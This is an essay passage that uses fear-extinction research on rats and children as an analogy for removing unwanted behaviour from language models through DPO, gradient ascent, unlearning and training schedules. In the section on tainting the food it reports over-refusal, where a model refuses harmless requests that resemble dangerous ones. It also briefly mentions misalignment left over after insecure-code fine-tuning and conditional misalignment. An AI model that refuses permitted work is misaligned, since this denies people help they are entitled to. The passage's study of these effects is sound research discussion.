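Pairing a feared cue with something good often reduces fear quickly and can make the cue more likeable. Its effect on relapse seems to depend on the procedure and the test, and the results from rats suggest it can make relapse worse when the setting changes.

### Pushing down, pulling up, or both

A developer who wants a model to stop giving a bad answer faces a similar choice. The argument for supplying a replacement is simpler here, because it rests on the fact that the probabilities of the model's possible answers must add up to one, rather than on psychology.

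Gradient ascent only pushes down. It reverses the sign of the ordinary training step, so that the loss on the bad examples rises:

θ(new) = θ(old) + η × ∇L

The first difficulty is that gradient ascent has no natural end. The loss −ln *p* grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Its gradient with respect to the token's score, the number that the model converts into a probability, has size 1 − *p*. In ordinary training this gradient shrinks as the model improves, to 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, but in gradient ascent it grows as the bad answer becomes rarer, reaching 0.99 when *p* is 0.01. Training therefore keeps changing the weights at nearly full strength long after the bad answer has become rare, even though other answers depend on those weights too.

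Gradient ascent also doesn't specify what the model should do instead. Suppose a model answers a prompt with a vicious insult 60% of the time, a milder insult 30% of the time and a polite reply 10% of the time. If training removes the vicious insult and leaves the other two scores unchanged, the milder insult rises to 75% and the polite reply to only 25%, because the training did nothing to favour the polite reply.

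Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a more general limit on methods that receive only the trained model and the examples to forget. In one of their examples, a learner stores only the smallest number in its training data. It stores 3 whether it was trained on 3, 5 and 9 or on 3, 8 and 9. After forgetting the 3, it should store 5 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the stored model is identical in both, so no such method can get both right. The limit applies even when the result only has to be close to what retraining would give. The proof concerns simple learners, and the limit would not apply to a model that had memorised all its data, but it shows why the bad examples alone may not contain enough information to determine what should replace them.

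Fine-tuning only on good answers teaches the model a replacement response, but it makes bad answers less likely only indirectly. If it raises the probability of the polite reply from 10% to 70% and the insults shrink in proportion, a vicious insult that started at 60% still appears 20% of the time. Contrastive fine-tuning trains on pairs of good and bad answers, so each step can make the good answer more likely and the bad one less likely.

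Gradient ascent is only loosely like extinction, and contrastive fine-tuning is only loosely like counter-conditioning. In extinction, the experimenter stops the shocks, and the rat stops freezing because it no longer expects one. Gradient ascent suppresses the response directly, which in that respect makes it closer to the scolding that Jones refused to use. In counter-conditioning, the experimenter provides sugar and the rat learns on its own to approach, whereas a developer who fine-tunes a model on pairs provides the new response word for word. The model also feels no reward, and it has nothing like the hunger that made Jones's method work better.

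### The loss in direct preference optimisation

A common way to train on pairs is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, used it to make models less abusive. Its loss for one pair is

L = −ln σ( β ln[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β ln[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

and training minimises the average of this over all the pairs. The symbols have these meanings:

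- x is the prompt, y_w the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The letters stand for "winning" and "losing".
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer y after the prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability in the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
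- ln is the natural logarithm.
- β is a positive number, often about 0.1, that sets how much a change in the probabilities counts.
- σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The margin, m, is everything inside σ's outer brackets. It measures how far the model has moved towards the good answer and away from the bad one since training began. The loss is ln(1 + e^−m), which falls as m grows.

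The gradient shows how hard each step pushes:

∇L = −β σ(−m) × [∇ln π_θ(y_w | x) − ∇ln π_θ(y_l | x)]

A step against this gradient raises the good answer's log-probability relative to the bad one's. The factor σ(−m), which comes from differentiating the loss, shrinks the step as the margin grows. It equals 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. Pairs that the model already separates well therefore have little further effect, and pairs it gets wrong dominate the training.

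The following example uses a β of 0.1. The two middle columns give changes in log-probability since the start.

| | Good answer | Bad answer | Margin | Loss | Brake factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Good rises, bad falls | +2 | −6 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| Both fall | −2 | −10 | 0.8 | 0.371 | 0.31 |

At the start the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. In the next row the gap between the two changes is 2 − (−6) = 8, and multiplying by β gives a margin of 0.8. The good answer is about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start. The gap in the last row is also 8, so the loss is the same, even though the good answer's probability has fallen by a factor of about 7.4.

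This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap. When the two answers resemble each other, a step that makes the bad one less likely can make the good one less likely too. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which may be better or worse than either. A developer can guard against this by adding a weighted copy of the ordinary loss on the good answer, −ln π_θ(y_w | x). Before weighting, this term is 4 lower in the middle row than in the last row, so the total loss would be lower for the outcome where the good answer becomes more likely.

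Negative preference optimisation uses the DPO loss without the good answer, and is gentler than gradient ascent. It multiplies each gradient-ascent step by 2r / (1 + r), where r is the ratio of the bad answer's probability to its reference value, raised to the power β. This factor starts at 1. With β at 0.1, it drops to 0.54 once the bad answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, and to 0.01 once it has fallen by 50. The method therefore slows down as the bad answer becomes less likely, which gradient ascent does not. It still doesn't train the model on what to say instead.

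### What pairs did for abusive models

Zhang and colleagues had each model produce its own pairs. While the model wrote, a program compared each new word with a list of warning words that the model had drawn up from its earlier output. When a warning word appeared, the model judged whether the sentence was abusive and, if so, rewrote it. The original became the rejected answer and the rewrite became the preferred one. The researchers took 24,000 examples from a collection designed to provoke abuse, using 20,000 to make the training data and keeping 4,000 for testing.

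An automatic rater scored each answer from 0 to 100, and answers above 50 counted as toxic. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how unpredictable the text is. Lower values usually go with more fluent writing.

| Model | Toxic answers | Worst score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 39.5% → 20.0% | 96.8 → 90.6 | 1.85 → 4.44 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 38.3% → 21.5% | 95.6 → 92.0 | 2.77 → 3.26 |
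| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 33.7% → 8.0% | 94.4 → 90.2 | 5.38 → 4.84 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 37.1% → 13.7% | 96.8 → 90.4 | 2.11 → 4.82 |

The training reduced the share of toxic answers by 44% to 76%, but the worst answer from each model was nearly as toxic as before. These are small models from 2024, and larger ones may respond differently.

Training on the models' own rewrites worked better than training on pairs from elsewhere. Qwen2.5 gave toxic answers 13.7% of the time after training on its own pairs, compared with 30.7% after training on pairs from ChatGPT and 33.6% after training on human-curated pairs. Perhaps a response is easier to replace with something the learner already does, as when Jones used eating, which Peter did not have to learn. But the model's own pairs also came from the same collection as the test prompts, which could explain much of their advantage. The comparison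 didn't include models trained only on the rewrites or only against the toxic originals, so it doesn't show how much the contrast added.

### Tainting the food

Jones had warned that the pairing could make a child afraid of the food. This did not happen to Correia's rats. In a repeat of the experiment with sugar available on day 55, the treated rats sought it after the tone as reliably as on day 5. However, they had been through two extinction sessions before the pairing began, so their fear had already weakened.

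For a model, the food corresponds to the good behaviour that the developer wants to keep. The most familiar damage to that behaviour is over-refusal. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process. The question is worded much like a request for help with violence, and training that lowers the probability of answering one can lower it for the other.

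Damage can also be more diffuse. Perplexity rose in three of Zhang's four models and more than doubled in two of them. The writing may not be worse, since text can become less predictable by being less repetitive, and Zhang and colleagues consider the new values acceptable. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not fall. But such tests are a poor check for over-refusal, because a model can keep its knowledge and still refuse harmless requests. Testing it on harmless prompts that look dangerous is a better check. Fine-tuning can also do damage when nothing is wrong with the new examples, as Qwen3's lower alignment score after fine-tuning on secure code showed.

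The usual remedy is to mix in retained data, which consists of ordinary prompts paired with the answers the developer wants to preserve. The most useful are probably harmless prompts that resemble the bad ones, each paired with a helpful answer, because the model learns from them which prompts the correction should not affect. Retained data also supplies some of the information that Radić and colleagues prove can be missing from the bad examples.

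Another remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for one position in a text is

Σ p_ref × ln(p_ref / p)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens, p_ref is the reference model's probability for a token and p is the trained model's. If the two agree, the penalty is zero. If the reference gives two tokens 0.8 and 0.2 and the trained model gives them 0.5 each, it is 0.19. The training adds this to the loss with some weight, so that it changes ordinary answers only where the correction is worth the cost.

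DPO has a weaker restraint of this kind built in. With a larger β, a smaller change in the probabilities produces the same margin, so the updates start to shrink sooner and the model tends to stay closer to the reference. But the reference is normally the model that misbehaved, and holding the new model close to it on every prompt would also preserve the fault. The developer should therefore apply an explicit penalty mainly to prompts where the old model behaved well.

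## Going by small steps: when gradual change matters

Jones brought the rabbit closer to Peter gradually, and Wolpe treated his cats in much the same way. In fine-tuning, developers usually switch a model to good answers all at once, but they could change the examples gradually instead. Experiments on rats suggest that gradual change can make a fear less likely to return, though only under some conditions, and "gradual" means different things in different experiments.

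### Three procedures with one name

| Procedure | What changes | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded exposure | The feared thing | Rabbit caged across the room | Rabbit nibbling the child's fingers |
| Gradual extinction with rarer shocks | How often a shock follows the cue | Often | Never |
| Gradual extinction with weaker shocks | How strong the shock is | Half strength | No shock |

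Jones used graded exposure. Peter's seventeen steps went from a weak form of the feared thing to a strong one, and the rabbit did him no harm apart from one scratch. In gradual extinction, the cue is at full strength from the start, and the bad outcome continues for a while but becomes rarer or milder. To use gradual extinction with Peter, Jones would have had to put the rabbit on his lap in the first session and let it scratch him, then make the scratches less frequent or less hard.

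Jones had a different reason for going slowly than researchers who use gradual extinction. She kept the rabbit far enough away for Peter to go on eating, which also spared him distress. In gradual extinction, researchers fade out the shocks because they hope to change the animal's old memory instead of adding a new one beside it. So evidence that going slowly helps in one method isn't evidence that it helps in the other.

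### Rarer shocks

Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, compared stopping shocks at once with making them gradually rarer. (This Jones is Carolyn Jones, then at the University of Texas, not Mary Cover Jones.) Each rat heard a tone three times, and each time the tone ended with a shock to the feet. The next day, all the rats heard the tone 24 more times in the same box. The standard group got no more shocks. The gradual group got five, on tones 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15, so the gaps between them grew. The reversed group also got five, on tones 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15, so the gaps shrank. No rat got a shock on the last nine tones. The gradual and reversed schedules differed only in the timing of one shock, which came on tone 3 for the gradual group and tone 13 for the reversed group.

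Some of the rats then waited 30 days for a final test. Others got two shocks without the tone, as a reminder, and heard the tone again a day later. The table gives the percentage of time the rats spent freezing during the tone.

| Group | Delay test: end of extinction | Delay test: 30 days later | Reminder test: end of extinction | Reminder test: after the shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
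| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reversed | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The reminder shocks brought back much of the fear in the standard and reversed groups but little in the gradual group. The gradual group also showed less fear after 30 days, but that difference was much smaller. The larger effect calls for some caution because only eight to twelve rats in each group took the reminder test. The gradual group also froze less before the tone began, so part of its advantage may have been less fear of the box.

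In their *Corrigendum*, Gershman, Jones and colleagues (2021) removed one rat they had wrongly included. The main result held, but in the corrected data the gradual and reversed groups froze more on the day after extinction than at the end of it, while the standard group did not. Gradual extinction looked worse than standard extinction after one day and better after thirty days. Someone who tested only on the next day would have picked the wrong treatment. Developers could make the same mistake with a model, since they often test it straight after fine-tuning.

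### Weaker shocks

In *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested weakening a shock gradually instead of removing it at once. Their rats first learned to fear a tone paired with a 0.8-milliamp shock. Over the next three days, the gradual group heard eight tones a day, each paired with a shock of 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1 milliamps, while the standard group heard the tone alone. Both groups then heard the tone alone for one or more days. Two weeks later, the gradual group froze less than the standard group. In a second experiment, the groups did not differ reliably after the delay, but the gradual group froze less after a reminder shock.

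The controls are the best part of the study because they show that the shocks had to weaken step by step. One group got the same weak shocks as the gradual group but in scrambled order, and after a reminder its fear returned as much as the standard group's did. Another group went straight from 0.8 to 0.1 milliamps and stayed there for three days. After a delay, its fear came back as the standard group's did, so the gradual group's benefit did not come from learning that the shock had become weak.

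Each group had only eight rats, and the benefit showed up after a delay in some experiments and after a reminder in others. That would be worrying on its own, but Kennedy and colleagues also pooled all six experiments. The 46 rats with gradual extinction froze clearly less after the delay than the 47 with standard extinction, a large difference of 0.89 standard deviations.

However, when the rats had learned the fear in a different chamber, or when three weeks passed between learning the fear and treating it, gradual extinction led to *more* fear at the later test than standard extinction did. Both conditions usually apply to patients, who come for treatment long after a fear began and in a different place, as Peter did.

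An older experiment also gave evidence against weakening the outcome. Gershman and colleagues describe work by Kehoe and White on a reflex of the rabbit's inner eyelid, in which conditioned responses shrank as the unpleasant stimulus weakened but recovered between sessions. Gershman's group suggested that an animal may not feel equal reductions in strength as equal, so one step still seems abrupt. Kennedy's results show that weakening can work in rats, but they don't explain why it failed in rabbits.

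### No clear answer in people

In *The effect of gradual extinction training*, Wang, Luck and colleagues (2024) tried Gershman's three schedules on 108 people, using pictures of a fish and a bird, and a shock that was unpleasant but not painful. They measured sweating and asked participants how strongly they expected a shock. The results were inconclusive because the fear had not gone by the end of gradual extinction, so the study couldn't test whether it would return.

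The participants seem to have worked out the schedule. In the gradual group, the gaps between shocked pictures grew from two to five, so the next shock would have been due on picture 21. Their expectation of a shock rose until then and fell only after no shock came. Wang and colleagues admit that this reading is speculative, but it could plausibly explain why a treatment for rats might fail in people. Another problem with the design was that the background colour changed between learning and extinction, to test for renewal. In Kennedy's rats, a change of surroundings at that point had reversed the benefit.

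So far, the evidence for gradual extinction comes mainly from rats. The earlier human studies that Wang and colleagues review are inconclusive. In one, people startled less after gradual extinction, but this difference was already present before the test of whether fear returned. In another, which used chocolate mousse instead of shocks, people were slower to expect the mousse again but wanted it just as much. Quintero's group tested 339 people across three experiments and found no advantage for gradual extinction.

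### Large surprises and new memories

Both groups of rat researchers started from the idea of a latent state, a learner's implicit guess about which situation it is in. This idea suggests why one extra shock early in extinction, or three days of weaker ones, might make a fear less likely to return. The learner keeps a separate memory for each state. If events roughly match what it predicts from the current memory, it assumes the situation is the same and edits that memory. If they are very different, it assumes the situation is new and starts a new memory, which leaves the old one intact. Kennedy and colleagues call this state-splitting.

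When the learner meets the cue again, it weighs the memories by how likely each state seems:

expected shock = P(old state) × V(old) + P(new state) × V(new)

V is the strength of shock that each memory predicts. Suppose the old memory predicts a full shock (V = 1) and the new one predicts no shock (V = 0). Just after extinction, the rat is nearly certain that it is still in the new state. If P(old state) is 0.05, it expects a shock of 0.05. After some weeks, the two states may seem equally likely, and the expected shock rises to 0.5, which is spontaneous recovery. A reminder shock makes the old state seem even more likely, which is reinstatement. If extinction has instead weakened a single memory to almost nothing, no stronger memory remains for time or a reminder to bring back.

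The Rescorla–Wagner rule measures surprise with an error term, λ − V, the outcome minus what the animal expected. If a rat expects a full shock of 1 and the shocks stop abruptly, the error is 1, ignoring the sign. If the experimenter instead halves the shock, the error is 0.5. Once the rat has learned to expect 0.5, halving the shock again gives an error of 0.25. After further learning, the next halving gives 0.125. When the rat has learned to expect 0.125, removing the shock entirely also gives an error of 0.125.

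Suppose any error above 0.6 opens a new memory. The threshold is invented for this example, but with it the rule sorts Kennedy's four treatments correctly.

| Treatment | Largest error | New memory? | Return of fear in Kennedy's rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone alone | 1 | Yes | More |
| Shock halved each day | 0.5 | No | Less |
| Straight to the weakest shock | 0.875 | Yes | Like tone alone |
| Scrambled shocks | 0.775 | Yes | Like tone alone |

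The scrambled figure assumes a learning rate of 0.2. The scrambled group's first shock was 0.4 milliamps, or half strength, which lowers the expectation from 1 to 0.9. The next was 0.1 milliamps, or 0.125 of full strength, so the gap between the expected and actual shock is 0.9 − 0.125, or 0.775. The abrupt stop and the halving both removed the shock without any weak shocks out of order, but only the abrupt stop splits the memory.

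The example also fits an experiment by Popik and colleagues, who found that going straight to a 0.1-milliamp shock did reduce the return of fear. Their rats had learned the fear with a shock of only 0.5 milliamps, so the drop on the same scale is 0.5, below the threshold. Kennedy and colleagues explain the difference between the studies this way, but they proposed the explanation after seeing both results.

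Explaining the effect of a change of chamber requires a further assumption. In Cochran and Cisler's model, the one Kennedy's team tested, only surprises about the shock can split a memory, so the model wrongly predicts that the chamber won't matter. If a strange chamber added 0.2 to the surprise, halving the shock there would bring the total to 0.7 and open a new memory. The rat would then store the weak shocks in that new memory and learn that the tone means danger there too, which might be why gradual extinction did worse than no shocks at all.

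### Where the account is weaker

The simple threshold doesn't explain the result of Gershman's experiment. The gradual group got a full shock on tone 1 and nothing on tone 2, so the error on tone 2 was about 1. Under this rule, the group's memory should have split at once, as the reversed group's should have. The two schedules also allowed about the same amount of unlearning. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no splitting, the expectation of shock ends at 5% of its original strength after the gradual schedule and 6% after the reversed one.

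More elaborate versions treat shocks as a matter of probability, so that one missing shock need not mean a new situation. Even so, Song, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference*, report that the original version could not explain why the gradual and reversed groups differed. They had to add several assumptions:

- Recent events count for more when the animal guesses which state it is in.
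- Recent trials also count for more when it estimates how likely a shock is.
- Between sessions the animal settles on its single best guess and drops the alternatives.
- It tends to repeat what it did on the previous trial.

With these additions, the model put the three treatments in the right order, but it did not reproduce the amounts of freezing or the overall rise in fear in the reversed group. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they tailored the model to the results, so it is a possible explanation rather than a test of the theory.

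*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* (Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones, 2022) offers another explanation, without separate states, in which the animal learns about the box as well as the tone. Suppose the tone predicts a full shock, 1, and the box predicts 0. During extinction, both are present when no shock comes, so both predictions fall. If they fall at the same rate, the tone reaches 0.5 and the box −0.5. These sum to 0, so learning stops, but the tone keeps half of its original fear, which returns in a different box. In this account, shocks early in extinction keep the animal's attention on the tone instead of the box, so the animal unlearns more of its fear of the tone.

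This alternative matters for AI because the Rescorla–Wagner rule is a gradient step on the squared error. A learner that only follows a gradient can therefore keep an old response while a safety signal suppresses it, without inferring which situation it is in or forming new memories.

### The same schedules in training

Each of the three procedures has a rough equivalent in fine-tuning.

For an AI model, graded exposure means ordering the training prompts. The developer measures how often the misbehaving model gives the bad answer to each prompt, then trains it to give good answers, starting with the prompts that rarely trigger the bad answer and moving on to those that usually do.

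The developer copies the rarer shocks by keeping some old answers among the training targets and gradually reducing their share, say from a half to a quarter, an eighth and finally none. The developer copies the weaker shocks by blending the probabilities of the old and new answers within each target. At first each answer has a probability of 0.5, then the old one has 0.25 and the new one 0.75, and so on.

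A little algebra shows that the last two are almost the same. Suppose the model gives the old answer probability *p* and the new one 1 − *p*, with no other answers in play, and let *q* be the old answer's share of the target. The loss is

L = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its gradient with respect to the gap between the two answers' scores is *p* − *q*. This has the same form as the Rescorla–Wagner error, with the model's probability in place of the animal's expectation. Training settles when *p* equals *q*. It makes no difference to the average step whether *q* is a blend within every example or the share of old answers in a large batch. A rat that gets half as many shocks is having quite a different day from one that gets shocks of half the strength, but for a model the two schedules differ only by the random variation between batches.

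There are two practical problems. First, the schedule has to start below the rate at which the model already misbehaves. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o misbehaved on at most a fifth of the test questions, so starting with bad answers in half of the targets would make such a model worse. Second, if *p* is only 0.2, even an abrupt switch to good answers gives an average error of 0.2, so a gradual schedule has little surprise to reduce.

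The other problem is that every old answer among the training targets gives the model practice at the unwanted behaviour. Unlike a shock, which happens to a rat, an old answer is the behaviour itself. Machine learning researchers mix in old material to stop models from losing what they have learned, and *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting.

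Mixing old text into new training can preserve much of what a model learned before. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) describes a model with 405 million weights that was trained on English text and then on German. Its loss on the English text rose by 1.39 after the German training, but using English text for a quarter of the new training data removed 1.23 of that rise. This suggests that leaving old answers in the training data for long could preserve the response being removed, although the English text did not contradict the German as a bad answer contradicts a good one.

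Smaller changes do have one known advantage, which is that they do less damage to a model's other abilities. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) tested training a model on target answers it had rewritten in its own words. As more of the rewritten answers replaced the originals, the model's weights moved less and it kept its other abilities better. This is a reason to choose good answers that are close to what the model would already write, but it doesn't show that the bad answers are less likely to return.

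### What the order of examples does

The closest neural-network counterpart to Gershman's experiment is *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 207 people sorted eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. Sorting by one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. Most learners pick up this simple rule first and then have to stop applying it to the exceptions.

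Everyone saw each bug equally often over 240 trials, but in different orders. In one group the share of exceptions rose from none to half, in another it fell from half to none, and in a third it stayed at a quarter. The researchers also trained a small network on each person's exact sequence. The table shows how many learners were using both the rule and its exceptions at the end.

| Share of exceptions | People | Networks |
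|---|---|---|
| Rising | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Constant | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Falling | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The order of training examples can change what a network learns, even when the examples are the same. Rubruck and colleagues think that a network that has settled on a simple rule hardly responds to other features any more, so the gradients for those features are weak. They think a gradual increase in exceptions helps the network recover them. In support of this, people and networks with more practice at simple tasks benefited more from the gradual increase.

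But the rising order also put the most exceptions just before the test, while the falling order put none there. Some of the difference may be due to recent examples counting for more. Gershman and colleagues avoided this problem by ending every schedule with nine tones without shocks. The task also differs from removing a bad habit, because the old rule remained correct for most of the bugs.

Research on gradual training of language models has mostly studied teaching new skills, and the results conflict. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) found that training on reasoning problems from easy to hard worked better than random order, and that hard to easy worked worst. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) found that easy-to-hard order had no consistent advantage over random order on deductive reasoning, across several model families and with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It would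 therefore be unwise to assume that small steps help a language model, even when it is learning a new skill.

### Forgetting the easy examples first

*CUFG* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to unlearning and calls it curriculum unlearning. The method ranks the examples to forget by how confident the model is about them, divides them into groups and removes the groups in order from easy to hard.

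For each group, the method fine-tunes the model on the data to keep. At each step it also computes the direction the weights would move if the model were learning the unwanted examples. If the ordinary step is too close to that direction, the method averages it with a step in the opposite direction. Otherwise it uses the ordinary step unchanged.

Miao and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, not language models. When the network had to forget 10% of its training images, they used four measures to compare the result with a network retrained from scratch, including accuracy on new images and whether an attacker could tell which images had been in the training data. The average gap was 2.18 percentage points with the curriculum, 2.38 when the method removed everything at once, and 4.90 with plain fine-tuning. Most of the improvement over fine-tuning therefore came from the corrected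 steps, and very little from the curriculum. Accuracy on the forgotten images was slightly further from the retrained network's with the curriculum than without it. The whole procedure took 5.44 minutes, compared with 84.37 for retraining.

The main results compare the curriculum only with forgetting everything at once, so they don't show that easy-to-hard is the right order. *CUNO* (2026), which applies curriculum unlearning to models of networks such as social graphs, gives an argument for each order. Removing easy examples first disturbs the model least and lets it stabilise before the harder ones. Removing hard examples first makes the largest changes while the model is still close to its original state and best able to absorb them. *Curriculum Approximate Unlearning for Session-based Recommendation* (2025) also uses easy-to-hard order, for systems that suggest products, on the assumption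 that removing low-impact examples early steadies training.

For language models there is at least a way of telling which examples are hard. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, look at the circuit behind each answer, meaning the internal connections that most affect it. They first find some examples that unlearning removes readily and some that resist it, and combine the circuits of each kind into an easy and a hard reference. A new example's difficulty is

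(1 − s_E) / [(1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)]

where s_E is its circuit's similarity to the easy reference and s_H its similarity to the hard one. With similarities of 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25, which is fairly easy.

Cheng and colleagues tested the score on a collection of facts about invented authors. Unlearning was on average 14.1 points less effective for a set the score marked as hard than for the usual set of facts to forget, and 3.3 points more effective for an easy set. Easy facts depended more on connections in the early and middle layers, and hard ones on connections near the output. The references came from examples that had resisted one unlearning method, so it is not too surprising that similar examples resisted similar methods. Still, the score works before any unlearning, so a developer could use it to plan a schedule. Cheng and colleagues left testing whether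 such a schedule helps to future work.

Like Jones's procedure, curriculum unlearning starts with the easy cases. But it spreads the examples out over time and removes each one in a single step. Neither the work on curriculum unlearning nor the work on the difficulty score tests whether fading out a response makes it less likely to return.

### Does gradient descent open new memories?

An ordinary training step has no threshold for surprise. A larger error changes the same weights more, and no rule sets the old weights aside and starts afresh. If nothing else mattered, an abrupt switch would be the most effective treatment, because it produces the largest errors.

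The English and German experiment fits this picture, since the more drastic change of data led to more forgetting. Loss rose by 1.39 after the move from English to German, against 0.27 after a move to another collection of English text. Under the latent-state account, the drastic change should have protected the old memory. But loss measures only the model's performance on the old text, and poor performance doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

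*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a fast change in a model's outputs from a slow drift in its internal representations. This is some evidence that, early in fine-tuning, the behaviour has often changed while most of what produced it remains. The result would look like a protected old memory, but the old material survives because the training was short, not because the first good answer was unexpected. A gradual schedule might then do better only because it takes longer, in which case an equally long abrupt one would do as well.

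A model can also learn to behave differently in different situations, since its answer depends on the whole prompt. Retraining may attach the good behaviour partly to features that the retraining prompts share, and leave the bad behaviour in place for other prompts. In Paskewitz's account, extinction similarly attaches safety to the box. Conditional misalignment may be an example in models. So gradient descent can produce something like separate states, but we lack evidence that large errors cause them or that small errors prevent them. Varying the prompts may do more to prevent them than retraining more slowly.

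### A test with four schedules

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of gradual and abrupt schedules for removing a response from a language model, though the experiment would not be hard to run. Models trained on insecure code give bad answers to test questions too rarely to be suitable, so it would be better to teach a model a harmless habit that it shows nearly every time, such as answering cooking questions in rhyme. The experimenter would save a copy of the model from before it learned the habit, for comparison.

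The treatment could use 4,000 cooking questions, 700 of them with rhymed answers and 3,300 with plain ones. Every schedule would use exactly the same questions and answers in five blocks of 800. Only the placing of the rhymed answers would differ:

| Schedule | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual | 400 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
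| Reversed | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| Scrambled | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 0 |

In the abrupt schedule, all the rhymed answers come first. The last block of every schedule contains only plain answers, like the nine tones without shocks. The learning rate should stay constant, because lowering it during a run, as is usual, would give the later examples less weight. The blocks may have to be longer than this, since the halving works as intended only if the model's rate of rhyming has adjusted to each reduction before the next one.

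After the last block, the experimenter would check how often each model still rhymes, then train it on a few rhymed answers and count the steps until the habit returns. The same training on the copy from before the habit would show how many steps a model needs if it never had the habit. Questions in a different format would test for renewal. Each schedule would need several runs with different random seeds, because small differences between single runs mean little.

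If large errors protect an old response, the habit should return most slowly after the gradual schedule and about equally fast after the other three. If the rhymed answers act mainly as practice, the habit should return fastest after the reversed schedule, where they come latest, and slowest after the abrupt one. If only the total amount of training matters, the habit should return at almost the same speed after all four. Slow relearning would not prove that the habit had been erased, though. Bouton and colleagues found that rats that had received occasional rewards during extinction relearned more slowly, and proposed that the rats had learned not to expect one reward to lead to another.

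A developer would want one more training run that uses only the 3,300 plain answers. If the habit returns as slowly after that run as after the gradual schedule, there is no reason to train a model on more of the answers it is supposed to stop giving.

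## Learning from others: peers, demonstrations and descriptions

Vincent, the toddler who learned to fear the rabbit from a crying child, lost his fear when another boy, Eli, led him over and got him to touch the animal. Jones did not mention any use of food or small steps. But Vincent both saw a child who was not afraid and touched the rabbit without being harmed, so the case can't show which of these worked. Experiments in the 1960s partly separated the two.

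### Dogs, with and without a playmate

In *Principles of Behavior Modification*, the Stanford psychologist Albert Bandura (1969) called Jones's results with imitation variable, though she had counted imitation as one of her two successful methods. He suspected that a child who sees someone walk straight up to a frightening animal may look away and so learn nothing. In 1967 he, Grusec and Menlove therefore combined demonstrations with a gradual approach to the animal.

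The experimenters worked with young children who were afraid of dogs. In eight short sessions, one group watched a fearless child play with a dog, a little more boldly each time, at a party meant to counteract their anxiety. A second group watched the same performances without the party. A third had the party and saw the dog, but no child played with it. A fourth had only the party.

The final test was to climb into a playpen with the dog, lock the gate and stay there alone. Of the children who had watched the fearless child, 67% did so, compared with relatively few of the others. They also did better with an unfamiliar dog and when tested a month later. Adding a party made little difference, which is some evidence against the idea that a pleasant accompaniment is the main thing that reduces fear, though a party may please a child less than candy pleases a hungry one. Seeing the dog without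 the fearless child was no more effective than the party alone.

The next year, Bandura and Menlove replaced the live performance with short films. A film of one boy with a dog reduced the children's fear, but few of them passed the playpen test. Films of several boys and girls with many dogs, from small to large, worked about as well as the live performance had.

### Snakes and a guiding hand

In 1969 Bandura, Blanchard and Ritter treated adolescents and adults who were so afraid of snakes that some could not do their jobs or go camping. They compared four groups, matched for how strongly people avoided snakes. *Observational Learning in Therapy*, a chapter in the textbook Psychology of Learning, gives the share of each group who could let a snake lie in their lap by the end.

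| Treatment | Passed the final test |
|---|---|
| Live demonstration with guided participation | 92% |
| Film of people handling snakes, with relaxation | 33% |
| Wolpe's systematic desensitisation | 25% |
| None | 0% |

In guided participation, the experimenter first handled the snake while the client watched from a safe distance. He then held it by the head and tail and asked the client to touch it. A client who couldn't do this put a hand on the experimenter's hand and slid it down to the snake. The experimenter gave less and less help until the client could let the snake loose in the room and catch it again.

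The comparison gives this treatment an advantage, because the clients in the other groups never touched a snake during theirs. The 92% therefore can't be attributed to watching alone. When the untreated group later saw the film without relaxation, 45% passed. Relaxation therefore did not seem to raise the success rate, though it reduced the number of viewings people needed. Everyone who still failed was then given guided participation and lost the fear within a few sessions.

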